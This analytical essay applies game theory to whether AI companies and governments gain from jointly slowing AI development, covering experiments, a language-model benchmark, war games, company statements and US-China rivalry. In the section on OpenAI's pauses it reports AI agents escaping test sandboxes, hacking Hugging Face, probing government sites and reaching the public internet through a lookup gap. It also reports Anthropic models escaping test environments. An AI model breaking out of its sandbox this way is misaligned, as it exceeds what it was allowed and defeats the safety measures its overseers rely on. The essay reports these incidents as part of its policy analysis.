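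Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested how much uncertainty about a tipping point it takes for cooperation to fail. Their theory predicts that cooperation succeeds if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than a critical width and fails if it is wider. People in the laboratory behaved largely as predicted, and their behaviour was very sensitive to uncertainty near that critical width.

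In the example, suppose developers can buy safety one unit at a time at a cost of 1. If the possible thresholds cover a range of 10 units, each extra unit within that range cuts the risk by 10 percentage points and is worth 2, so it makes sense to buy it. If they cover 40 units, each extra unit is worth only 0.5, which is less than it costs. Buying stops making sense once the range exceeds 20 units, which is the loss divided by the cost of a unit.

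In these experiments, groups that knew the threshold tended to contribute what they had proposed and pledged, while groups that didn't know it pledged less than they had proposed and gave even less. Cooperation was harder still when groups didn't even know how likely each threshold was, though early signs that others were willing to contribute helped.

All this is bad news for an AI slowdown, because nobody knows at what level of capability developers would lose control of their systems, or how much safety work would prevent it, and developers disagree about the odds. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can pace themselves along a safety threshold partly because they know exactly where it is. Real developers might agree that a threshold exists and still each judge that one more model probably won't cross it.

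According to Climate Central, Barrett thinks countries will do too little unless they know the climate threshold almost exactly, which he considers impossible. AI could be different if developers expect a much greater loss. In the last row of the table, a developer gains from slowing even though it doesn't know where the threshold is, because it cares enough about the risk it would remove by itself. If the loss is large enough, uncertainty about the threshold turns the stag hunt into harmony, and no agreement is needed.

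Which row applies depends on how the developer itself values the loss. A company may count the end of its business and the deaths of its staff but place little weight on harm to everyone else. It may also doubt that any threshold is within reach. The experiments can't settle which row applies, because no laboratory can threaten its participants with anything like the worst outcomes of AI.

Better measurement could still help where uncertainty leads to a prisoner's dilemma. Tests that narrowed the range of capability levels that might be dangerous would make each developer's restraint more decisive, so slowing would become more of a strategic complement. Checking whether a rival has slowed wouldn't provide this benefit on its own.

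### How people behave in global games

In the threshold experiments, everyone had the same information. Economists have also run laboratory tests of global games, where information is private and noisy. In 2004, Frank Heinemann, Rosemarie Nagel and Peter Ockenfels published an experiment in which people chose between a sure payment and a risky action that paid off only if enough others took it. Most followed a cutoff rule, as the theory predicts, but they tended to take the risky action somewhat more readily than predicted. Their behavior differed surprisingly little depending on whether they saw the true state or a private signal of it.

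Michal Szkup and Isabel Trevino later found a larger departure from the theory. Their participants came close to the outcome that was best for everyone when they had very precise private information. The theory predicts that they would settle on the action that would be better if the other player were equally likely to choose either one.

In the earlier stag hunt with private readings of the danger, both developers race at a danger of 1.5, although they would be better off slowing together. Given these results, people in that position might well manage to slow. The theory seems to predict the form of people's strategies more reliably than the exact cutoff, and it may predict too much racing at moderate dangers. However, both experiments used games of complements, so they provide little evidence about what people would do if slowing were a substitute. They also involved small sums and no catastrophe.

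### Language models in dilemmas, stag hunts and chicken

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, gave similar choices to AI systems. They used the language model GPT-5.1 to pick out the risks involving several actors from a catalogue of 1,612 AI risks, and to write a scenario for each game that seemed to fit. This produced 1,535 usable scenarios, including 490 prisoner's dilemmas, 379 games of chicken and 317 stag hunts. In one of the prisoner's dilemmas, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same choice.

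Of the 1,612 risks considered for the scenarios, 604 involved genuine strategic interaction, and each of these fitted three different games on average. A verbal description of an AI risk therefore usually fits more than one game. Whoever writes the scenario chooses between them by deciding, for example, whether the worst outcome is mutual racing or being left behind.

The researchers tested 15 models, each playing both sides. The table shows how often the two sides reached the outcome with the highest combined payoff.

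| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 92% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 91% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 91% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 87% | 26% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 54% | 20% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 77% | 57% |

A player who cared only about the stated payoffs would cooperate more in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma. Gemini 3 Flash did so, but Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.2 cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma, which suggests that they were responding to something besides the payoffs, such as the moral tone of the story.

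The models' responses to different presentations support this explanation. When Cobben and colleagues added explicit numbers to the stories, the share of socially best outcomes in prisoner's dilemmas and chicken fell by about 11 percentage points. When they showed only the numbers, the models chose the selfish equilibrium in 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. The same model can therefore look cooperative or selfish in the same game, depending on how the game is described.

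The researchers also added institutions to the scenarios, using six models. A trusted mediator who privately advised both sides raised the share of socially best outcomes by 31 percentage points, from a baseline of 62%. Binding contracts raised it by only 3 points.

In chicken, messages and contracts made collisions more common. Both sides refused to give way in 6% of cases when they had neither, 26% when they could exchange messages and 38% when they could sign contracts. The rate rose because models that were told the other side would give way often refused to do so themselves, as players do when K is negative, and both sides received the same assurance. A slowdown agreement could fail in the same way if it persuaded each developer that its rivals would hold back.

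These results are limited because the models had nothing at stake and the contracts were only sentences added to a prompt. The researchers checked that the payoffs were in the right order for each game, but that order does not determine the sign of K in a prisoner's dilemma. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. The benchmark is most useful as a warning to anyone who asks a language model for advice about an AI race, since the answer may depend more on the wording of the question than on the incentives.

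### War games about an AI race

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which teams act as the United States, China and leading technology companies while AI becomes more powerful. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what happened in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players, and at least 39 included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

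Each turn, teams secretly choose policies and decide how to divide their research effort. Near the end, they may be able to deploy "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. The facilitator then rolls dice to determine whether the system is safe.

No team delayed deploying such a system because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered the choice in almost every game. Many of the players knew about AI risk, and the company teams had often spent earlier turns urging governments to take it seriously. Companies tended to neglect safety research until the last moment or tried to get governments to pay for it.

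Teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly in only a few games. In those games, the facilitator then asked each team in secret whether it was complying, and usually at least one team with substantial research resources was not. Teams sometimes paused earlier in the game, before the most advanced systems were within reach, and games with these earlier pauses often ended better.

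This pattern fits the earlier models in which restraint lasts only while there is time to respond to cheating. But Intelligence Rising runs on a fixed schedule, so players can see the end coming, while real developers don't know which move will be their last. Agreements may therefore collapse more often in the game than they would in reality.

The safety rule also affects the incentives, because each team that deploys gets its own roll and the story ends badly if any system is unsafe. If each roll had a one-in-six chance of failure, for example, one deployment would create a 17% risk and two would create a 31% risk. Because the risks are independent, the danger makes restraint only a weak complement, and a team that held back while its rival deployed would still remove almost half the danger. Players who really feared the bad ending would therefore have had a strong reason to hold back even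 if their rival deployed.

None of them did, which suggests that they cared more about winning. Each team has its own victory conditions, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the game as implicitly zero-sum. Players lose almost nothing themselves if the final roll ends in catastrophe, and there is a prize for winning, so both gains from slowing are probably negative. Real executives have far more to lose and to win than players do, and role-play can't measure how much more.

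Players also had to guess how the people they represented would behave. When a team playing a technology company rushes to deploy, it may be revealing its own preferences or its opinion of technology companies. Most players came from Europe or the United States, and they usually portrayed China as at least as careful about safety as the American government. This is weak evidence about Chinese policy because it shows how Western players imagine China.

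War games are better at revealing moves that a simple table of payoffs leaves out. In quite a few games, the side falling behind launched an attack, often a cyberattack, to stop the leader from deploying. Theft of AI systems or research secrets was also common, and it could erase a lead overnight. Attacks and theft would both lower T, the payoff in the two-player table from racing while the rival slows, and so raise both G1 and K. They would also make war more likely.

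The facilitators came to think that good outcomes often require an agreement that lets each state keep its autonomy, whoever wins the race. Like Tan's proposal to share the winner's gains, such an agreement would make losing less frightening and raise both gains from slowing. Under either arrangement, though, the winner might break its promise.

The evidence is mainly three facilitators' memories, supported by written records for 17 of the 43 games. All three helped design the game, judged the results of players' actions and co-wrote the paper. The core rules stayed essentially the same across the series, so the games can't show whether teams would have held back under different incentives. A more informative series would keep the scenario fixed and change the victory conditions, for example by making every team lose its prize after a catastrophe.

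## What AI companies have said and done about slowing

AI companies don't publish their payoffs, so outsiders have to infer them from what the companies say and do. This is hard because companies with very different payoffs have reasons to make the same promise.

### What an offer to slow reveals

In both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma, companies can sincerely offer to slow if everyone else does, and they may make the same offer in other games.

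| Company's game | Would it offer to slow if everyone does? | Would it stay slow once rivals had slowed, with no penalties or monitoring? |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | Yes | Yes |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Yes, with enforcement | No |
| Chicken | Yes, hoping that rivals go first | No |
| Deadlock | Perhaps, if it expects nobody to accept | No |

The stag hunt differs from the others only in the last column, where all of a developer's main rivals slow. No frontier developer has yet been in that position.

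Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. If the company would make the offer 90% of the time in a stag hunt and 75% of the time in a prisoner's dilemma, hearing the offer raises the observer's estimate of a stag hunt to only 55%. Conduct could be much more informative. If the company would stay slow when unwatched 80% of the time in a stag hunt but 10% of the time in a prisoner's dilemma, learning afterwards that it had stayed slow would raise the estimate to 89%.

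We can learn a little more from what a company asks for than from its offer to slow. Proof that rivals have slowed is enough in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma something must also make racing less attractive, such as a penalty of more than 2 in the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Companies have asked for both proof and changed incentives. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, mainly so that others can verify its promises about pacing. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposed better monitoring and government interventions "that shift incentives".

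A company that asks for penalties wouldn't necessarily cheat without them. It might prefer to slow down if its rivals do, as in a stag hunt, but worry that one of them, perhaps one that takes the danger less seriously, would prefer to keep going even if everyone else slowed, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

We may learn more about K from a company's account of the danger than from its offer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a commentary on Amodei's essay, Downes (2026) repeats Anthropic's view that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" but achieve little else. If a lone pause removes little danger and a joint pause removes a lot, slowing is a strategic complement. But Anthropic also has an interest in this view, because it excuses the company from pausing first.

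### From the employees' letter to the chief executives

In June 2026, according to Axios, Anthropic became the first frontier laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' letter, followed in July. Its 1,171 signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research.

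The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown would require, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down. A company can favour having this option whether or not it would gain from a joint slowdown, since an unused option does it little harm. Many signatories' payoffs also differ from those of their employers. An engineer who fears a catastrophe doesn't have to explain lower revenue to investors. The signatories who added comments did so in a personal capacity.

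One of them, John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Common knowledge could matter a great deal in a stag hunt, where private doubts about the danger can be enough to make both developers race, but it wouldn't help in a prisoner's dilemma.

Schulman also wanted laboratories to start designing coordination mechanisms before the government got involved. Competition law is one obstacle. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned that antitrust law might prevent the verified joint pause Anthropic had suggested, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports similar fears inside the laboratories. Companies that all wanted to slow together might still wait for legal protection, so the absence of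 a private agreement is weak evidence against a stag hunt.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further in early September. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary, Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI would withhold further scaling on its own if necessary, but that it couldn't solve the problem alone and the world needed ways to enforce commitments to safety standards. That willingness to act alone implies that G0 becomes positive at some level of danger, which would give OpenAI the upper dominance region that the standard theorems need. In that summary, Pachocki didn't commit OpenAI to a date or a measurable trigger.

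On the same day, OpenAI reported that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a human (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). Automating research while calling for a slowdown can be consistent, because a company in a stag hunt would do both for as long as it expected its rivals to race.

Amodei published the September essay on Saturday the 12th. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the leaders of three rival companies endorsed it within nine hours. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier development. Demis Hassabis, chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

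They had endorsed something milder than a pause. Amodei wrote that pacing means taking enough time to make each model safe and letting outsiders confirm that it is, not halting training. The plan has three steps. The first is embedded evaluators, which Anthropic committed to without waiting for anyone else. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, which Amodei thinks will require government support. The third is coordination with authoritarian governments.

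Anthropic acted alone on verification but made slower development depend on others. One would expect this if it thought G0 was positive for transparency and negative for pace.

Amodei also said that a 2023 call for a pause had made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He now thinks that one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. That greater benefit raises R, the payoff when everyone slows. If a lone pause wouldn't provide as much time, because rivals would reach dangerous capabilities anyway, S hardly changes, and both G1 and K rise. Progress in safety research can therefore make slowing more of a complement by making the extra time more useful.

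Amodei limits the offer, saying that American companies can slow only by as much as their lead over China, because Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them. Anthropic has also written that democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development. The company may therefore see slowing as a stag hunt with its American rivals but still refuse to slow if a Chinese rival keeps racing.

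By the end of November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei was proposing legislation to slow development, but still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. On this account, G1 may be positive for a modest slowdown and negative for a complete halt, even one that everyone joined. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland disagrees and wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, resuming only if negotiations fail and China seems determined to race. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, longer than the American lead, so moderate pacing within the United States wouldn't be enough.

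### Do the leading companies gain from slowing together?

Critics of these calls suspect a commercial motive. According to The AI Daily Brief, the main complaints about the employees' letter included that companies were seeking rules to protect them from competitors (regulatory capture) and that they were asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei called for a slower race, his company was winning it and preparing to go public.

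A leader has more reason to favor a joint slowdown, because it may preserve the lead. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the leading state is willing to pause at a much lower level of danger than the trailing state. Amodei's proposal is therefore better evidence about Anthropic's payoffs than about OpenAI's or xAI's.

If the critics are right that companies want a slowdown for the same reason cartel members want to restrict output, each company gains when all of them hold back but gains even more by breaking the agreement while the others keep it. That is a prisoner's dilemma, so a voluntary slowdown wouldn't be stable, and the companies would want the government to punish cheats. This would explain their requests for regulation.

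The companies have some answers to the charge that they support slowing out of self-interest. Altman and Musk backed the proposal although, by Karpf's account, Anthropic was beating OpenAI, and a company that is behind has less reason to lock in the current ranking. They might still gain from rules that kept out newcomers. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts this only in part, arguing that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its near-term disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice because of circumstances that are hard for outsiders to see.

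In a post that Berkowitz quotes, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that a refusal would show they were after regulatory capture. But a company in a stag hunt might also refuse. If joint slowing works only when every major developer takes part, two companies that slow while Google, xAI and Chinese laboratories race will lose ground and remove little of the danger. Accepting the dare would show that the two companies were willing to slow without enforcement, but refusing it would not show whether they are in a stag hunt.

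A company could test whether rivals would follow, at lower risk, by pausing for a limited time. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, recommends that one company stop capabilities work, move the staff to safety and product work, and resume training if nobody follows. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, a company that pauses alone for one period gets 0 instead of 2. If its rival then joins, both get 4 instead of 2 in each period of the joint slowdown. If that slowdown would last ten periods, a 10% chance that the rival joins is enough to justify the attempt. This assumes that the company can resume where it left off, but in a real pause it might permanently lose customers or staff.

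Irving also questions whether a conditional promise is easier to obtain than a pause. To keep such a promise, a company has to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals have slowed or would slow in response, and companies rarely act on such evidence. The promise could therefore fail even in a true stag hunt, because each company is waiting for evidence that never becomes clear enough.

### Clauses about rivals in written policies

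Some companies' safety policies also refer to rivals. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. This is a promise to stop racing while a rival continues, so it implies that G0 can be positive when the rival is trustworthy and close to AGI. OpenAI decides which projects qualify, and it has kept competing with Anthropic, although Karpf and others thought Anthropic was ahead in 2026.

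The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises first to confirm that the risks have changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to check that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a September 2026 post about the dangers of its Astra model, still linked to this version.

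Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 warns that whether the company adopts the measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 allows the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival passes the same danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasons that its own system would then add little to the risk. In the terms used earlier, D(2) − D(1) is small, which is the condition that makes slowing a complement.

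Taken at face value, these three policies describe something like a stag hunt in safety measures. Each company keeps its safeguards while the others do the same, and may reconsider if a rival doesn't. But the clauses allow a company to reconsider without requiring it to, and the companies can rewrite them. The clauses also cover safeguards rather than speed, although having to finish safeguards before releasing a model usually delays the release.

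Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, dropping its firm commitment to pause when safeguards weren't ready. The new version promised a delay only if Anthropic both led the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. Requiring a lead fits the models in which a leader loses less by slowing than a laggard does. The change also makes a pause less likely in a close race, when companies in some of those models have the most reason to cut corners.

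### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI slowed or stopped some of its work several times between July and October 2026.

| Date | What OpenAI did | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| July | Paused model training | Its agents had broken out of a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face |
| 7 August | Reported pausing some work and slowing Astra | Astra might have critical cyberattack capabilities |
| 18 August | Announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning | Both of these concerns |
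| 20 September | Stopped one training run | An agent had reached the public internet |
| 25 September | Announced a wider pause covering its most capable models | The same incident |
| 1 October | Ended the pause | It had added safeguards |

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, and OpenAI, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, describe the August events. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, counts the September pause as the second in three months and dates the first to July. The measures announced in August may have been part of that first pause, or too limited to count as a separate one.

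In September, an OpenAI agent working on a search task was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the system that looks up internet addresses and used it to reach a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI admitting that it had assumed in its safety case that the model couldn't access the live internet. OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had fixed the gap and tested the system further.

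The pause affected only internal work. ChatGPT and OpenAI's developer services ran as usual, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI also decided to abandon the affected training run and start a new one with more safety measures, which would have required more time and computing power.

OpenAI paused while its rivals were free to carry on, and its condition for resuming concerned its own safeguards, not theirs. So it apparently benefited from slowing alone for a short repair after an incident, which is a small exception to the claim that no company can slow unilaterally without putting itself at too great a disadvantage. The pause lasted eleven days, about 3% of a year, while Amodei hopes that a slowdown could provide an extra year or two.

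The danger also fell partly on OpenAI itself. Condon reports that other OpenAI agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer, and that lawmakers were pressing the laboratories to slow down. A company whose agents break into other people's systems risks lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of customers. If these risks of racing don't depend on what rivals do, they raise G1 and G0 by the same amount, so they can explain a pause without affecting K.

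OpenAI said it expected to "hit pause" again. It has since changed how it trains models, and its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes a system that can cut off a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Such tools should make future pauses easier and more frequent, but if faults in OpenAI's own systems are again the cause, the pauses will still be little evidence of how it responds to rivals.

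### How rivals responded

An incident that stops one developer but not the others could show whether slowing is a strategic complement. If rivals slowed when OpenAI did, that would suggest complementarity, and if they sped up, it would suggest substitution.

The September pause was too short to show how rivals would respond. OpenAI announced the wider pause on 25 September and ended it on 1 October, so rivals had six days to react. Training a frontier model takes months, and a company that released a model that week would have planned the release long before. There is no clear public evidence that any rival slowed down or sped up because of either the August or the September pause. Rivals may still have reacted, since a company could shift computing power or bring forward a training run without telling anyone.

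Anthropic held back some of its own work during the same period. 北京商报 reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability teams, froze the setup of some reinforcement learning environments and paused non-essential training. It did so after reviewing more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and finding three incidents in which its own models had escaped from test environments. Both companies were responding to similar faults in similar systems, which makes it hard to tell whether either was also reacting to the other. Bloom and colleagues faced the same difficulty with ordinary research budgets, which often move together because firms share opportunities rather than because they are responding to rivals.

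Even a clear response from Anthropic would have been hard to interpret. When OpenAI pauses after an accident, its rivals learn both that a competitor has slowed and that AI is more dangerous than they thought. Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. A rival that followed this advice would be reacting to the danger, and might have slowed just as much if OpenAI had not paused. A better test would be a slowdown whose cause reveals nothing about AI's dangers, such as a data centre fire or a chip shortage, and that lasts long enough for rivals to change their plans.

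The clearest case of one company matching another is on access for outside evaluators. When Amodei committed Anthropic to giving them employee-like access, Altman replied the same day that "we will do the same" (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). About two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four outside groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

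Amodei's theory is that companies match each other in this way because of hiring. When job candidates tell the companies they turn down that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If so, a company that adopts a safety measure raises its rivals' gain from adopting it, which makes the measure a strategic complement. But a company can admit evaluators without falling behind its rivals. OpenAI may also have had other motives, since Altman said it had been discussing pacing for weeks, and a White House accord later in September encouraged similar steps.

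Evaluators would still be useful for a slowdown, because they could report whether a company was keeping its promises. Karpf objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors, whom Amodei takes as a model, work only because the government can impose serious penalties. A slowdown would also need such penalties if the companies are in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but not if they are in a stag hunt or can respond to cheating by racing again.

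### Stock listings and the price of slowing

Investors can change the game by selling shares in a company that slows. Suppose the resulting fall in its share price costs the company v if it slows alone and u if everyone slows. Then G0 falls by v and G1 falls by u, so K rises by v − u.

| Cost of slowing alone (v) | Cost of slowing together (u) | G1 | G0 | K | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 3 | Stag hunt; 67% confidence needed |
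| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −5 | 5.5 | Stag hunt; 91% confidence needed |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −3.5 | 3 | Prisoner's dilemma |

If investors mainly care whether a company keeps up with its rivals, v is much larger than u. Slowing is then more of a strategic complement, but each company needs more confidence that its rivals will slow before it will slow itself. If investors dislike slower growth whatever the reason, the two costs are about equal, and a stag hunt can turn into a prisoner's dilemma.

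The stock market's reaction in September suggests that u is above zero. Connor Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, notes that AI stocks fell in the days after the four leaders called for an industry-wide slowdown. This is some evidence against the cartel theory, under which a joint slowdown should have raised the value of the leading companies. The evidence isn't strong, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed its shares, and AI stocks include chipmakers that would sell less in any slowdown. Some investors may also have sold because the warnings frightened them.

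The pressure is greatest just before a company sells shares, because a lower share price means it raises less money. Anthropic was in this position in September, as it prepared to go public. Karpf takes Amodei's failure to delay the listing as a sign of limited concern. But a company that expects its rivals to keep racing needs money to keep up, whether the game is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma.

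Altman, by contrast, said in September that OpenAI wouldn't go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Postponing a listing is costly, so it is better evidence of concern than an endorsement on social media. It also spares OpenAI daily pressure from its share price, which should make a later slowdown easier. However, OpenAI might also have had commercial reasons to wait, and its private investors still expect it to grow.

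## Governments as rivals and as rule-makers

The United States and China are rivals in AI, and each also makes rules for the companies inside its borders. These roles conflict, because a government that fears losing to a foreign rival has less reason to slow its own companies.

### The case for a national race

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for racing in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. The series' central claim, quoted in *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025), is that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) "will give a decisive military advantage", which would leave whoever comes second at the winner's mercy.

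A military prize raises T, the payoff from racing while the rival slows, and lowers S, the payoff from slowing while the rival races. If T rises by as much as S falls, G1 and G0 fall equally and K stays the same. A large enough prize therefore makes racing dominant without making slowing a strategic substitute.

Aschenbrenner also argued that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it for safety work. This reduces K, because a lone racer has a lead to use and close rivals don't, so T rises while P barely changes. Adding 1.5 to T in the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0 turns it into a prisoner's dilemma and halves K from 3 to 1.5. If the slower country benefits just as much from the leader's safety work, S also rises by 1.5 and K falls to zero.

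Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that the plan would work. The plan assumes that China wouldn't start a war to stop the American project, that Washington could then impose a safety regime at an acceptable cost, and that it would want to. The last assumption matters most for T, because a lead adds no safety unless the leader is willing to give up some of that lead.

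President Trump has shown little sign of that. In September 2026 he said the United States was "leading China by a lot" and would keep it that way, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He compared fears about AI to "hoaxes" such as global warming and said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

That last remark is an argument against sharing technology, not against a joint slowdown, which could leave the American lead intact. But someone who thinks the danger is imaginary and expects to win may well prefer mutual racing to mutual slowing. That game is called deadlock, and no assurance about China would change the decision. Bessent, however, complains that America can't pause because China won't, which leaves open the possibility that America would pause if China did. The two men's arguments for the same policy therefore imply different games.

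Many other defences of racing concern only G0. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a blog post about Roussel and colleagues' model, quotes a 2025 American Enterprise Institute article arguing that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It would if China kept going, but that leaves open whether America would gain from a moratorium that China also observed.

### The trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman accept that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They argue that the same assumptions make racing extremely dangerous, for three reasons that affect the payoffs differently.

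The first is war, since a nuclear power that expects to lose its deterrent might attack the leader's data centres and chip factories before the project is finished. This threat mostly lowers T, because a rival that still thinks it can win has less reason to attack.

The second is loss of control. A decisive advantage would probably require very rapid progress, which would leave little time to develop ways to control the system. A system that could defeat any army would also threaten the state that built it. If one such project is enough to cause disaster, T, S and P all fall, so G1 rises and G0 hardly changes.

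The third is that the few people in charge of the system could seize power at home. This lowers T for the country's citizens, but perhaps not for the officials who decide whether to race, since they might gain that power.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. Their payoff table contains a slip. Read in the usual way, with the row player's payoff first, it makes cooperation dominant, so the game would be harmony. The intended payoffs are apparently R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. K is 9 on either reading. With the intended payoffs, holding back is a state's better choice if it is more than about 11% sure that its rival will hold back too.

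Katzke and Futerman write that verification "could be far from perfect", but that is true only if governments think the risk of losing control is high. In one of their own examples, America thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that if it holds back there is a 20% chance that China will build it. America considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. On these assumptions, it would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too. In general, the confidence it needs is 100% minus its estimate of the risk of losing control.

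Katzke and Futerman cite Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's finding that arms control is rare because verification must reveal enough to detect cheating but not enough to threaten the inspected state's security. This balance is hardest to strike for technologies that are widespread in the economy and whose military and civilian uses look alike. Katzke and Futerman think that general AI fits this description but that a superintelligence project would stand out because of its enormous data centres.

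They concede that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could weaken this advantage. Their optimism also depends on superintelligence coming from a separate project. If companies instead reach it by gradually improving the products they already sell, inspectors would face a situation much closer to the hard case.

### Can racing provoke a rival?

*Against racing to AGI* starts from the case for racing and changes one payoff at a time. The values of K below are illustrative, but each change shows how much one argument contributes.

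| Argument added | T | R | P | S | G1 | G0 | K | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Mutual racing is very dangerous | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| The winner may not dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | Border with stag hunt |
| Cooperation has benefits of its own | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 3 | Stag hunt |

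The paper discusses the danger of mutual racing more than any other topic, but that danger doesn't affect G1. The prisoner's dilemma ends only when the prize shrinks or cooperation becomes more valuable.

The paper gives reasons to expect a smaller prize. Companies can't yet stop a determined state from stealing their models, a laggard might sabotage the leader, and military strength may depend more on the number of drones and other weapons than on having the best AI. But if the winner can't dominate the loser, losing is also less bad, so S should rise too. Raising S from 0 to 1 in the last row brings G0 to zero, which means a state would lose nothing by slowing alone, so the paper's case against racing may be stronger than its table suggests.

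The paper also argues that racing makes the rival more likely to race. This changes the chance of ending up in each column of the table, but not the four payoffs. Suppose China is 30% likely to slow whatever America does. With the payoffs in the last row, America expects 1.5 from slowing and 1.6 from racing, so it races. If racing would cut China's chance of slowing to 10%, America expects only 1.2 from racing, so it slows.

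In the first row, provocation has to be much stronger to stop a race. If China is 10% likely to slow when America races, it must be more than 73% likely to slow when America slows. The argument also assumes that slowing is a complement for China, meaning that China is more likely to slow if America does. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a laggard sometimes races because the leader has paused.

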